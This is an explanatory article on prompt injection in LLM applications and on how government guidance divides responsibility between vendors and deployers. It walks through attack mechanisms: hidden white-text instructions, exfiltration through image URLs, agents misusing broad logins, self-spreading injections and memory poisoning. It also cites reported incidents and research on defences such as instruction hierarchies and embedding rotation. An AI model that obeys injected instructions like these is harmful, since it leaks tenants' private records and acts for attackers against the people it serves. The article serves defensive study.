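# Who is responsible for the security of tools, memory and untrusted input in LLM applications

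## What is prompt injection, and why do tools and memory make it dangerous?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM takes in text and produces a continuation. Part of the input often comes from strangers, through an email, a web page or an attached file, and a stranger can word it so that the model follows their instructions instead of those of the people who run the software. The harm depends mostly on what the software does with the model's output. A chatbot that only writes answers can mislead its reader, while one with access to a mailbox and a customer database can leak the database.

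### How text goes in and actions come out

An *LLM application* is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. For each call, the application assembles a new *context window*, which is all the text the model reads at one time. It includes standing instructions from the developer (whoever builds or adapts the model or the application) about the application's purpose, what tone to take and what to refuse. It also includes the user's request, documents the application has looked up, results from any *tools* it has already used, and notes saved from earlier sessions, which form its *persistent memory*. A tool is a function or outside service that the model can call, such as a search engine or a program that sends email.

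In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) noted with some surprise that developers using GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, assembled prompts by concatenating strings, which means sticking one piece of text onto the end of another. Developers now put markers around the parts to show which is which, but the markers are also text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) still wrote that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the word fragments in which a model processes language.

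The model's reply is also only text, so ordinary code has to turn it into an action. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a small assistant for *Not what you've signed up for* that shows the usual arrangement. They described each tool in the opening instructions and had the model check whether the user's request needed one. When the model's reply contains a request for a tool, the application's code finds the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This can repeat many times before the user sees an answer. An application that chooses and carries out several steps by itself this way is an *agent*.

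### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*Untrusted input* is text in the context window whose author has no authority over the application. Prompt injection exists because developers put such text beside their own instructions and then, according to David C, treat the reply as if a firm boundary separated the two. David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, made this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

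In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text into the application. An early victim was a recruitment startup that in September 2022 released a Twitter bot to answer any post about remote work. People soon found that they could mention remote work in a post and then tell the bot to do something else. They got it to repeat its own confidential instructions and threaten the American president.

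In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need access to the application and instead leaves the text somewhere the application will fetch it. The NCSC's example is a system for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score each CV against the requirements of the job, and the application supplies the candidates' CVs. One candidate has put a line in their CV that a human reader won't see, telling the model to disregard what came before and approve them for interview. If the model follows that line, it approves the candidate whatever the job requires, and the recruiter sees only a recommendation. People now do this in practice. In July 2026 Willison remarked that young people hide white-on-white text in their job applications.

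Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, in which a user gets round the model's own rules, for instance to obtain a recipe for napalm. A jailbreak embarrasses the model's developer, but a business that built a recruitment tool on the model may reasonably feel that it has no stake. Willison complains that developers dismiss prompt injection for this reason when they confuse it with jailbreaking. In practice the two overlap. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, it ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak, but the same sort of text worked when it came from a web page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines prompt injection as any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition would include most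 jailbreaks, so a count of "prompt injections" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

Prompt injection was reported a few months before it had a name. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022; Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The vulnerability became widely known in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed a command inside it instead. Willison proposed the term the next day, 12 September, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) says that he named the vulnerability but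 did not discover it. Nearly everyone had assumed that the attacker was the user until February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, which they called "a completely uninvestigated attack vector".

### One email, three versions of an assistant

A hypothetical housing association, a non-profit landlord, has bought an email assistant for its staff's shared inbox. The assistant reads tenants' mail about repairs, rent arrears and noisy neighbours, looks up tenancy records, sends replies and remembers preferences, such as one tenant's need for letters in large print. The association is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the application into use, and the company that sold it the assistant is the *vendor*. The tenancy records hold phone numbers, bank details and, for some tenants, a note that a violent former partner must not learn their address.

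Someone posing as a tenant sends an email reporting a dripping tap. Below the visible text, the sender has added a few lines meant for the model, written in white on a white background.

Suppose the assistant has no tools and can only summarise. A housing officer asks for an overview of the morning's forty emails, and the application puts them all into one context window. The hidden lines direct the model to report that nothing is urgent, so the overview leaves out another tenant's message about a smell of gas. The attacker didn't need to touch that message, because it was in the same context window as the hidden lines. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to produce wrong summaries of search results by a similar route, and they list emails from other senders among the things an attacker could make a model misreport. The harm still depends on the officer, who will miss the message about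 the gas only by relying on the overview instead of opening the inbox.

Even an assistant that only summarises may be able to send data to the internet through a feature that nobody thought of as a tool. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email product. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail, but a malicious email among the messages made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's online form. The attack worked because the application displayed images from the web. Fetching an image means sending a request to a web address, and the model's output can include stolen text in that address. Superhuman issued a fix.

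**With tools.** Suppose the assistant can also look up records and send email, as the association wanted. The hidden lines now tell it to find the records for a certain block of flats and send them to an outside address. The model's next reply contains a lookup request, which the application's code runs under the assistant's own login. That login covers every tenancy, because nobody could know in advance whose mail would come in. The records are added to the context window. The model's next reply contains a request to email them to the outside address, and the code runs that too. No one has stolen a password, and both actions look routine in the log.

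Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, meaning a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the same pattern in a purchasing agent. In the scenario, an organisation grants the agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker then gets in through a minor tool and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies also say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and one of their examples is an email assistant that can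 write to any inbox.

David C suggests judging the danger by working out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Willison's shorter test, for theft, is whether an application combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The housing assistant has all three by design. Users can also create the combination by accident, especially now that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources, makes it easy to mix tools from different suppliers. The test does not cover sabotage. If the assistant could cancel repairs, an attacker could do harm without getting any data out.

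An assistant that can send mail can also spread an attack. Greshake and colleagues built a mock-up assistant that handled prepared messages and could read an address book. They showed that a malicious email could make it forward the injected text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. In July 2026 Willison reported that Håkon Måløy had found a version of this attack in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. When someone uses a document containing hidden instructions as source material, those instructions can get Copilot to copy them into the new document, which then spreads them further. Microsoft had 144 days' notice, and when Willison published his report it had no mitigation for the whole class of attack.

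In the third version, the application has memory. The hidden lines contain an inconspicuous instruction to save a preference that letters about a certain estate should also go to a certain address. The officer notices nothing, deals with the tap and deletes the email. Three weeks later, a colleague starts a new session to write to a tenant on that estate. The application puts the saved preferences into the context window, including the planted one and the note about large print, and a copy of the letter goes to the attacker. Deleting the email made no difference because the instruction was already saved in memory.

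Greshake and colleagues tested this mechanism, now usually called memory poisoning, by giving their assistant a simple store for notes. An injected text made the model save part of the attack there. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user had it read the last conversation from memory, which reactivated the injection. The injection's only effect was to give the assistant a pirate accent. The result is a little limited because the user had to prompt the assistant to read its memory, though an application that loads its memories at the start of every session would remove that step.

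### How much it happens

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose top-ten lists many developers use to prioritise weaknesses. OWASP (2026) published its latest list for LLM applications in August, and prompt injection is first for the third edition running. Disclosure of sensitive information is second. "Excessive agency" has risen from sixth to third, and covers damaging actions that an application takes on unexpected or manipulated model output because it has too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act. The housing association's email involves all three risks, because an injection starts the attack, an over-broad login lets it run, and the resulting loss is a disclosure. OWASP also keeps a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and says the new LLM edition expands the mapping between the two lists.

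Prompt injection's first place reflects the judgement of practitioners, however. OWASP compared their ranking with thousands of recorded incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways to steal.

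Newer models are also harder to fool than the ones Greshake and colleagues attacked. In June 2026 Willison wrote up a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and extract a secret from it. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or running commands because an email told it to. Some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The housing association would be unwise to rely too heavily on this result, because its assistant has to look up private records and send replies in response to emails, and a flat rule against doing so would defeat its purpose. Willison was impressed but still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. David C expects prompt injection always to leave some *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards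 are in place, because of the way LLMs process text.

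## Whom does government guidance hold responsible?

In 2023, the cybersecurity agencies placed responsibility mainly on suppliers, who know how an AI system works and where it is weak. Later guidance has given deployers a growing share. The most detailed guidance on agents, from May 2026, divides responsibility by stage and assigns deployment and operation jointly to vendors and deployers. None of this guidance is law.

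### Suppliers first, then deployers

Britain's NCSC and America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. CISA (2023) announced the guidelines that November with the backing of 23 organisations, and ASD's ACSC (2023) also published them in Australia. The guidelines start from a simple arrangement in which a "provider" designs, builds and maintains the system, and a "user" gives it inputs and receives outputs.

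The agencies then concede that this arrangement is becoming uncommon. For example, a software firm may build an email assistant on another company's model and sell it to a landlord. The firm is then a provider to the landlord, but the agencies count both of them as users. They observe that users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to understand or deal with the risks of the systems they use. They therefore say that providers of AI components should "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further ...".

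A provider should build in safeguards where it can and make the most secure setting the default. Where it can't remove a risk, it should tell users about "the risks that they and (if applicable) their own users are accepting" and advise them how to use the component securely. It should also tell users which aspects of security they are responsible for, and supply good audit logs at no extra charge.

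Warning the customer is a fallback for most software flaws, but it is the normal case for prompt injection if David C is right that some risk always remains. A vendor could follow the guidelines faithfully and still supply an assistant that a well-worded email might steer, as long as the vendor warned the customer. So even under the text that places the most responsibility on suppliers, the customer ends up accepting a risk, and the supplier's duty is largely to disclose it.

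The agencies' definition of a provider also includes a public authority or other body that has a system developed for it and puts that system into service under its own name. A housing association that commissioned an assistant and ran it under its own name would be a provider to its staff, while remaining a user of the underlying model.

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners published guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), they wanted known vulnerabilities mitigated and wanted to give these organisations ways to detect and respond to attacks. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is meant mostly for organisations that run such systems "on premises or in private cloud environments", especially those that face serious threats. In its press release,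 NSA (2024) named defence companies and the owners of national security systems as the intended readers. The guidance does not apply to organisations "who are not deploying AI systems themselves". That excludes the many ordinary customers who only log in to a service the vendor runs on its own servers, probably including the housing association.

### The British code and the European standard

The British government then tried to write down who does what. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out in January 2025, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. It has 13 principles and five groups of "stakeholders":

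- *Developers* create or adapt a model or an AI system.
- *System Operators* embed or deploy one within their infrastructure. These are the deployers, but the group also includes businesses that do the deploying for others under contract.
- *Data Custodians* control the permissions and the integrity of the data that a system needs to function, or set the policies for its use.
- *End-users* are the employees and UK consumers who use the system.
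- *Affected entities* are other people and technologies that the system may touch, though the wording of this definition causes trouble.

One organisation can be in several groups. A business that creates a model and deploys it in-house is both a developer and a system operator.

The government labels the principles with the groups primarily responsible, but the labels rarely separate developers' responsibilities from system operators'. Eleven of the 13 principles apply primarily to both groups, and three of those eleven also apply to data custodians. Only the principle on documentation applies primarily to developers alone, and the principle on communicating with end-users has no label. Responsibility is divided mainly in the numbered provisions under the principles, where "shall" marks a requirement of the voluntary Code and "should" marks a recommendation.

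Provision 3.2 fits prompt injection best. Under it, threats that developers cannot resolve "shall be communicated to System Operators so they can threat model their systems". Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what consequences. The system operators then have to tell their end-users. They should describe the risk and its potential impact, and recommend what to do about it. This makes the second step of the 2023 duty to inform explicit, so the vendor would warn the housing association, which would warn the officers who answer the mail.

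System operators also have to vet any external component or provider, test the system before they deploy it, and log what the system and its users do. They have to apply controls to the risks they find, weighing the cost against their "corporate risk tolerance". If they choose a badly documented or badly secured component, they have to be able to justify the choice in writing and show the document to their end-users. Operators and developers together have to limit the system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires.

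The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the British text into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the British provisions nearly word for word, but its role definitions differ in two ways.

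First, an organisation can now be a system operator because it is responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, which makes it easier to count a vendor that hosts and updates its product as an operator alongside its customer. Second, ETSI links the roles to the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator can be a "deployer", but an operator can also be a provider "if they make changes to the system". A customer that adapts a product may therefore take on a supplier's role as well as its own.

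### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The British and European texts cover all kinds of AI systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* mainly covers LLM-based agents. ASD's ACSC wrote it with CISA, NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All six agencies had also signed the 2023 guidelines.

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. *Privilege risks* come from giving an agent too much access, as with the purchasing agent whose powers an attacker inherited. *Design and configuration risks* come from insecure choices when an organisation sets the agent up. In the agencies' example, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it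 stored at start-up.

The agencies list prompt injection under *behaviour risks*, the ways an agent may act unexpectedly or let someone exploit it. In their scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the request comes from someone outside the IT group.

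*Structural risks* come from the links between agents, tools and the outside world, because one faulty or malicious part can mislead the rest. *Accountability risks* arise because it is hard to find out afterwards what caused an action. For example, several agents, each with a narrow task, might together approve a payment they should have refused. If the logs are fragmented, it becomes "difficult to determine which component or design choice caused the error", and therefore difficult to assign responsibility for it.

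These categories describe how harm happens, and a single attack can fall into several. The tenant's email in the housing association's inbox exploits both the model's behaviour and a login with too much access, and the resulting log shows two actions that look routine. If the vendor and the association later argue about whose part failed, the log may not settle the dispute.

The agencies deal with responsibility through a label at the head of each section of recommended practices:

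| Section | "Most relevant" to | Who else may want to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing agents | Developers | Vendors and operators, when sourcing agents |
| Developing agents | Developers and vendors | Operators, when choosing agents |
| Deploying agents | Vendors and operators | Developers, to check that their products can support the practices |
| Operating agents | Vendors and operators | Developers, for the same reason |

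"Most relevant" is looser than "primarily responsible", the phrase used in the British and European texts, and the agencies don't define developer, vendor or operator. Under these labels, vendors still stay involved for as long as the agent runs. That makes sense for a hosted service, where the vendor has the servers and can change the model quickly.

In the two shared sections, though, it is often unclear whether the vendor or the deployer should act. The agencies name only operators when they recommend continuous monitoring and auditing of agents, but they name no one for most of the other recommendations. They say "system designers or operators" should decide when an agent needs human approval, which could mean either party. They also say organisations should "define legal accountability and risk ownership for agentic AI systems in policies" and clearly assign responsibility for errors,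 but they do not suggest who should have it, which in effect leaves the vendor and the deployer to settle the matter between themselves.

### Ireland's questions for buyers

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, 2026 advisory guidelines from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), gives public bodies some help to decide who is responsible. It broadly follows the ETSI standard but has seven principles instead of 13, and most of its advice takes the form of questions. Several are about the supplier. Has the buyer looked into the supplier's own supply chain, including the company that provides the underlying model? Does the contract require the supplier to disclose vulnerabilities and report incidents by a deadline? Have the two sides agreed how they will work together in an incident, with named contacts?

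NCSC-IE also works through two examples. In the first, a department of about 500 staff switches on a vendor's browser-based assistant, which has no access to mailboxes and receives only what staff submit. The department checks the vendor's security certificates, its subcontractors and its commitments on reporting incidents. It trains its staff and tries out the assistant with a small group for four weeks.

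In the second case, a large department builds its own public chatbot on an open-source model, with help from a specialist firm. The department has to do almost everything itself, from writing the threat model to tracking newly discovered flaws in the model and all the software around it. NCSC-IE attributes the difference partly to "how much of the system the organisation has built rather than bought". Other factors are how much data the system can reach, whether the public can use it and how much depends on its output.

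NCSC-IE states in a disclaimer that organisations "remain solely responsible for their own decisions", including those about security. The disclaimer is there partly to protect NCSC-IE, and it doesn't release vendors from any responsibility. Even so, NCSC-IE's position is very different from that of ASD's ACSC and its partners, who in 2023 told providers to take responsibility for their customers' security.

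### The housing association as buyer and as builder

The housing association could buy a finished email assistant, or its own IT team could write the application and pay to send text to a company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

The British government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* as a companion to its Code. The second arrangement is one of the guide's standard scenarios, and its several examples include a local council whose chatbot handles planning applications. Which provisions apply may depend on whether an organisation has developed its own model, or uses or fine-tunes someone else's.

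The table below applies the provisions of the UK government and ETSI to both cases. "Shall" and "should" are the words of the provisions.

| Duty | The association buys a finished assistant | The association builds one on a model's API |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Vendor: developer, perhaps also system operator. Association: system operator and data custodian | Model company: developer of the model. Association: developer of the application, system operator and data custodian |
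| Pass on threats that the developer can't resolve (shall) | Vendor tells the association, which tells its staff | Model company tells the association, which adds any threats from its own design and tells its staff |
| Vet suppliers and components (shall) | Association vets the vendor; vendor vets the model company | Association vets the model company and every other supplier |
| Limit permissions to what the function requires (shall) | Vendor and association | Association |
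| Document the design (shall) and let the deployer see the documents (should) | Vendor | Model company for the model; association for the application |
| Test for security (shall) | Vendor before release; association before deployment, with the vendor's support | Model company for the model; association for the application |
| Share the test findings with the deployer (should) | Vendor | Model company |
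| Log what the system and its users do (shall) | Association, though the vendor may hold the logs | Association |
| Provide security updates where possible (shall) | Vendor; association delivers them to its staff | Model company for the model; association for the rest |
| Support people after an incident (should) | Vendor and association | Model company and association |

An association that builds its own assistant takes over most of the vendor's duties without learning much more about the model, since the model company still decides how to train it and when to change it. The association does gain control over the code between the model and the tools. It can write a lookup tool that opens only one tenant's record at a time, while an association that buys an assistant is limited to the settings the vendor offers.

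The builder may also misread its own role. Under the Code's definitions, it is both a developer and a system operator. But in a list of common cases, the UK government describes an organisation that creates an AI system solely for in-house use as likely to be a developer. An association that relied on that list might conclude that keeping logs, a duty of system operators, was somebody else's job.

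### Duties without a clear owner

The guidance leaves some duties unassigned, most clearly where resellers are involved. The UK government says companies that sell models or components without developing or deploying them "are not likely to be in scope of this Code", and expects its codes on software and on governance to cover them. If the housing association bought its assistant through a reseller, the developer's warning about prompt injection would have to pass through a company with no duty under the Code to forward it. Provision 3.2 names the recipient of the warning but not the sender, so it doesn't fill this gap. ETSI has no group for pure resellers either. The agencies behind the May 2026 guidance include vendors in three of its four sections but don't ask them to pass warnings on.

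The Code makes both the vendor and the association responsible for permissions, which may be little better. Suppose the vendor's product works only with a single login that covers every tenancy. The vendor can say that the association chose to grant that access, and the association can reply that the product offered nothing narrower. Both have arguably failed to meet the same provision, and the Code has no rule for deciding between them.

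The British and European provisions do not mention persistent memory. A data custodian controls the integrity of the data that a system needs to function, and by that definition the association would probably be responsible for the assistant's saved preferences. However, the vendor may store them where the association can't inspect them. ASD's ACSC and its partners hold developers responsible for memory at the design stage, and vendors and operators responsible once the agent is running.

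The guidance does least for the tenants. They don't use the assistant, so they aren't end-users. They fit best among the affected entities, but the UK government defines these as people and technologies "that are not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, that excludes a tenant whose address reaches a violent former partner. The "not" looks like a drafting error, but ETSI kept it in the European Standard. Even without the "not", all the provisions offer affected entities by name is a recommendation that developers and system operators should support them during and after an incident.

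### Can deployers do what the guidance asks?

A deployer could fairly complain that it has duties it lacks the means to perform. It can't look inside the model, may never see the vendor's standing instructions, and may hear about a change only after the assistant starts behaving differently. The agencies broadly acknowledged this problem in 2023, when they wrote that users typically lack visibility or expertise.

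Expertise is also scarce in practice. NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with Irish public bodies. Few had AI-specific monitoring, and they consistently had trouble finding people who could manage AI security risks. Even if their vendors were completely open, such bodies would struggle to meet some of the British and European requirements, such as the one that system operators must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A housing association that has bought an email assistant is unlikely to have anyone who can do this.

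Staff can face the same difficulty. In the first of NCSC-IE's two examples, the department warns its employees that uploaded files may contain hidden text and tells them to upload only documents "whose full contents they have inspected". A housing officer can't find white text on a white background by reading the page, and an assistant connected to a shared inbox processes the mail even if no one has inspected it.

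The strength of the complaint depends on what suppliers have to disclose, and the British and European provisions require a fair amount. Besides the warning about unresolved threats, they require an external developer to tell the system operator how the system uses and stores end-users' data, notify the operator of security updates, and support the operator's testing. The developer must also provide "all necessary information to help System Operators" write guidance for their own users.

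However, developers are mostly advised, not required, to share the information that a deployer needs for its harder tasks. A system operator *shall* test before deployment and vet external components, but the developer only *should* share its own test findings and the documents that describe its safeguards and likely failures. The developer *should* also keep a record of changes to the standing instructions, and *may* let the operator see it. A vendor could therefore meet every firm requirement and still leave the association to test a product without knowing where it had already failed. A generous reading of "all necessary information" might close this gap, but the phrase belongs to a provision about user guidance, and a reluctant vendor would read it narrowly.

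The May 2026 guidance gives deployers less help than the British and European texts. ASD's ACSC and its partners want operators to monitor an agent's "internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs", which they can do only if the product exposes those processes. The agencies also want developers to build in thorough logging by default, which would help. But they don't require anyone to tell customers which weaknesses remain, whereas provision 3.2 of the British and European texts does.

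In an appendix of prerequisites, the same agencies advise organisations to use only components that "the owner fully understands and accepts the risks of". An organisation that took this literally could hardly use another company's LLM, and the advice is hard to reconcile with what the agencies wrote about users in 2023. They haven't withdrawn those earlier guidelines and still list them as further reading. The advice appears under the heading of development, so they may have meant it for developers.

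The complaint is weaker for prompt injection than for AI security in general. A deployer doesn't need to see inside the model to learn that an injection may succeed, because NCSC-IE has said publicly that models "cannot reliably distinguish between legitimate instructions and malicious content" in the data they process. The deployer also needs to know what a successful injection could reach, and the housing association knows this better than any vendor does. It knows, for example, which records contain a note about a violent former partner, so it can't blame the vendor's secrecy if it chooses to connect those records to an assistant that reads strangers' mail.

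The association can't find out for itself which attacks the vendor has tried against the product, whether the logs record each use of a tool, or how much notice it will get before the model changes. It needs the answers in the contract before it signs, so the Irish questions are more useful to a buyer than the labels in the joint guidance. A large department can probably insist on answers, but a small landlord buying a standard product on standard terms may not get any. It would then have to choose another vendor or keep the tenancy records disconnected.

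## Why can prompt injection not be fixed the way SQL injection was?

Programmers fixed SQL injection, the older attack that Willison named prompt injection after, by changing a few characters in each query. David C argues that LLMs will probably never have an equivalent fix, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. This explains why no vendor can promise a complete fix today, but it is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Some researchers have tried to build that separation and others have tried to prove that it can't exist, but neither effort has fully succeeded.

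### How programmers fixed SQL injection

SQL is the language in which most programs query a database. Suppose the housing association's website lets tenants type in a reference number to see their repairs, and a careless programmer pastes whatever they type into the query:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE tenant_ref = '" + ref + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

A tenant who types `T1042` gets the repairs for T1042. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the query to this:

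```
SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE tenant_ref = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the value early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everybody's repairs. The fix is a parameterised query:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM repairs WHERE tenant_ref = ?", (ref,))
```

Now the database receives the command and the value separately. It works out the structure of the command first, with the question mark standing in for the value, and then uses what the visitor typed. By that point the command can't change, so a quotation mark in the value is just another character. The database looks for a tenant whose reference is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type, because the separation holds for every input.

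SQL injection had a fix, but programmers were slow to adopt it. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare. Prompt injection has no comparable fix for programmers to adopt.

### Why a prompt has no placeholder

The email assistant's code may look much like the careless query:

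```
prompt = "Summarise this email for a housing officer:\n" + email
reply = model.generate(prompt)
```

Even if the programmer passes the email in a separate, labelled field, it ends up in the same sequence of tokens as everything else. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is from all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model never first identifies the instructions and then treats everything else only as data, so the stranger's words affect the next token through the same calculation as the developer's.

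He therefore regards filters, training and markers around untrusted text as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. This is slightly overstated, because a model that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat labelled text differently, and current models often do. But a model has only a learned tendency to ignore commands in untrusted text, whereas a database has no way to run a bound value as a command.

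David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy. For example, if a junior employee asks a print service that can open every file on a server to print the payroll, the service should check the employee's permissions instead of relying on its own. It can do this because the sender of the request is known. In the housing association's assistant, the model issues a request to look up tenancy records after processing an officer's question and forty emails. Ordinary code can confirm that the officer has logged in, but not whether the officer's words or a stranger's led to the lookup.

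His wording varies in strength. He writes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, and later that there is "a good chance" of this. Elsewhere he says that the risk can't be mitigated, though he introduces this with "I'd argue". This is an expert's opinion about LLMs as companies now build them, and he doesn't discuss whether they could be built differently.

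### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) started from the same comparison with SQL injection but were more hopeful. *The Instruction Hierarchy* argues that operating systems and databases became safer once they stopped treating all input as equally privileged, so a model should also learn to rank instructions, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in tool output. To teach this, the researchers inserted malicious instructions into low-ranking text and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen them.

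Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, state the rule exactly. Their ranking runs from system to developer to user to tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that the instructions of role *i* would allow. Going down the ranking, the permitted set becomes

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

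The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if some response can satisfy both it and every instruction ranked above it. No code applies this rule. If ordinary code could, it would give the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give. Instead, OpenAI rewards the model for responses that fit the rule, while a second model keeps generating new conflicts between instructions, in the hope that the model will also follow the rule when it faces unfamiliar attacks. It largely did, but it still failed about one time in eight against people who adapted their attacks to it.

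A model could follow this rule perfectly and still obey an injected instruction. If neither the developer nor the officer has said anything about copying letters, the hidden line that had letters about one estate copied to the attacker's address conflicts with nothing, and the rule read literally would let it through. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate during training. *IH-Challenge* relies on someone higher in the hierarchy having written a prohibition that covers the injected instruction.

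*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes allowing any number of ranks, so that a configuration file could outrank a downloaded add-on. The developer marks each passage with a number and adds instructions for resolving conflicts. Both the numbers and the instructions are text in the prompt, so this again depends on the model following them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why role labels have such a weak effect on models. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activations, which label each passage had been given. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, part of which was the model's own private reasoning.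 The classifier rated that part 85% likely to be reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words.

So the model does distinguish between speakers, which David C's account doesn't quite allow for. But it relies mostly on how the text sounds, which an attacker controls. The same measure of the model's confusion about who was speaking also predicted real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

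### Building the separation into the model

If text labels are too weak, the application could mark tokens in a way that no text can imitate. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this at the model's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "send" has the same embedding whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. With ASIDE, the application specifies which tokens are data, and the model rotates each pair of numbers in those tokens' embeddings by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). An attacker can't undo the rotation by changing the text. The rotation preserves the relations among the data tokens, so the model can still use what it has learned about language.

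Zverev and colleagues tested this rotation on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards. They fine-tuned the models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none containing attacks. The models became much better at following a stray instruction when it appeared among the instructions and ignoring it when it appeared in the data. Injections also succeeded less often, but they did not stop working. On average, they succeeded 4.9% of the time instead of 14.7% on one set of attacks, and 36% instead of 45% on another. When the researchers gave the injected words ordinary instruction embeddings again, a model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation was responsible for the improvement.

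ASIDE is the nearest thing so far to a parameterised query inside a model. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens, which gives the model reliable information about which tokens are data. Unlike a parameterised query, it doesn't stop the later layers from acting on those tokens, and they can't simply ignore them, because the model has to use an email's text to summarise it. An older method, ISE, adds a learned offset to the data embeddings instead. ISE also separates instruction and data tokens perfectly at first, but its advantage over an ordinary model largely disappeared in the later layers, and on average attacks worked about as well as they did without ISE.

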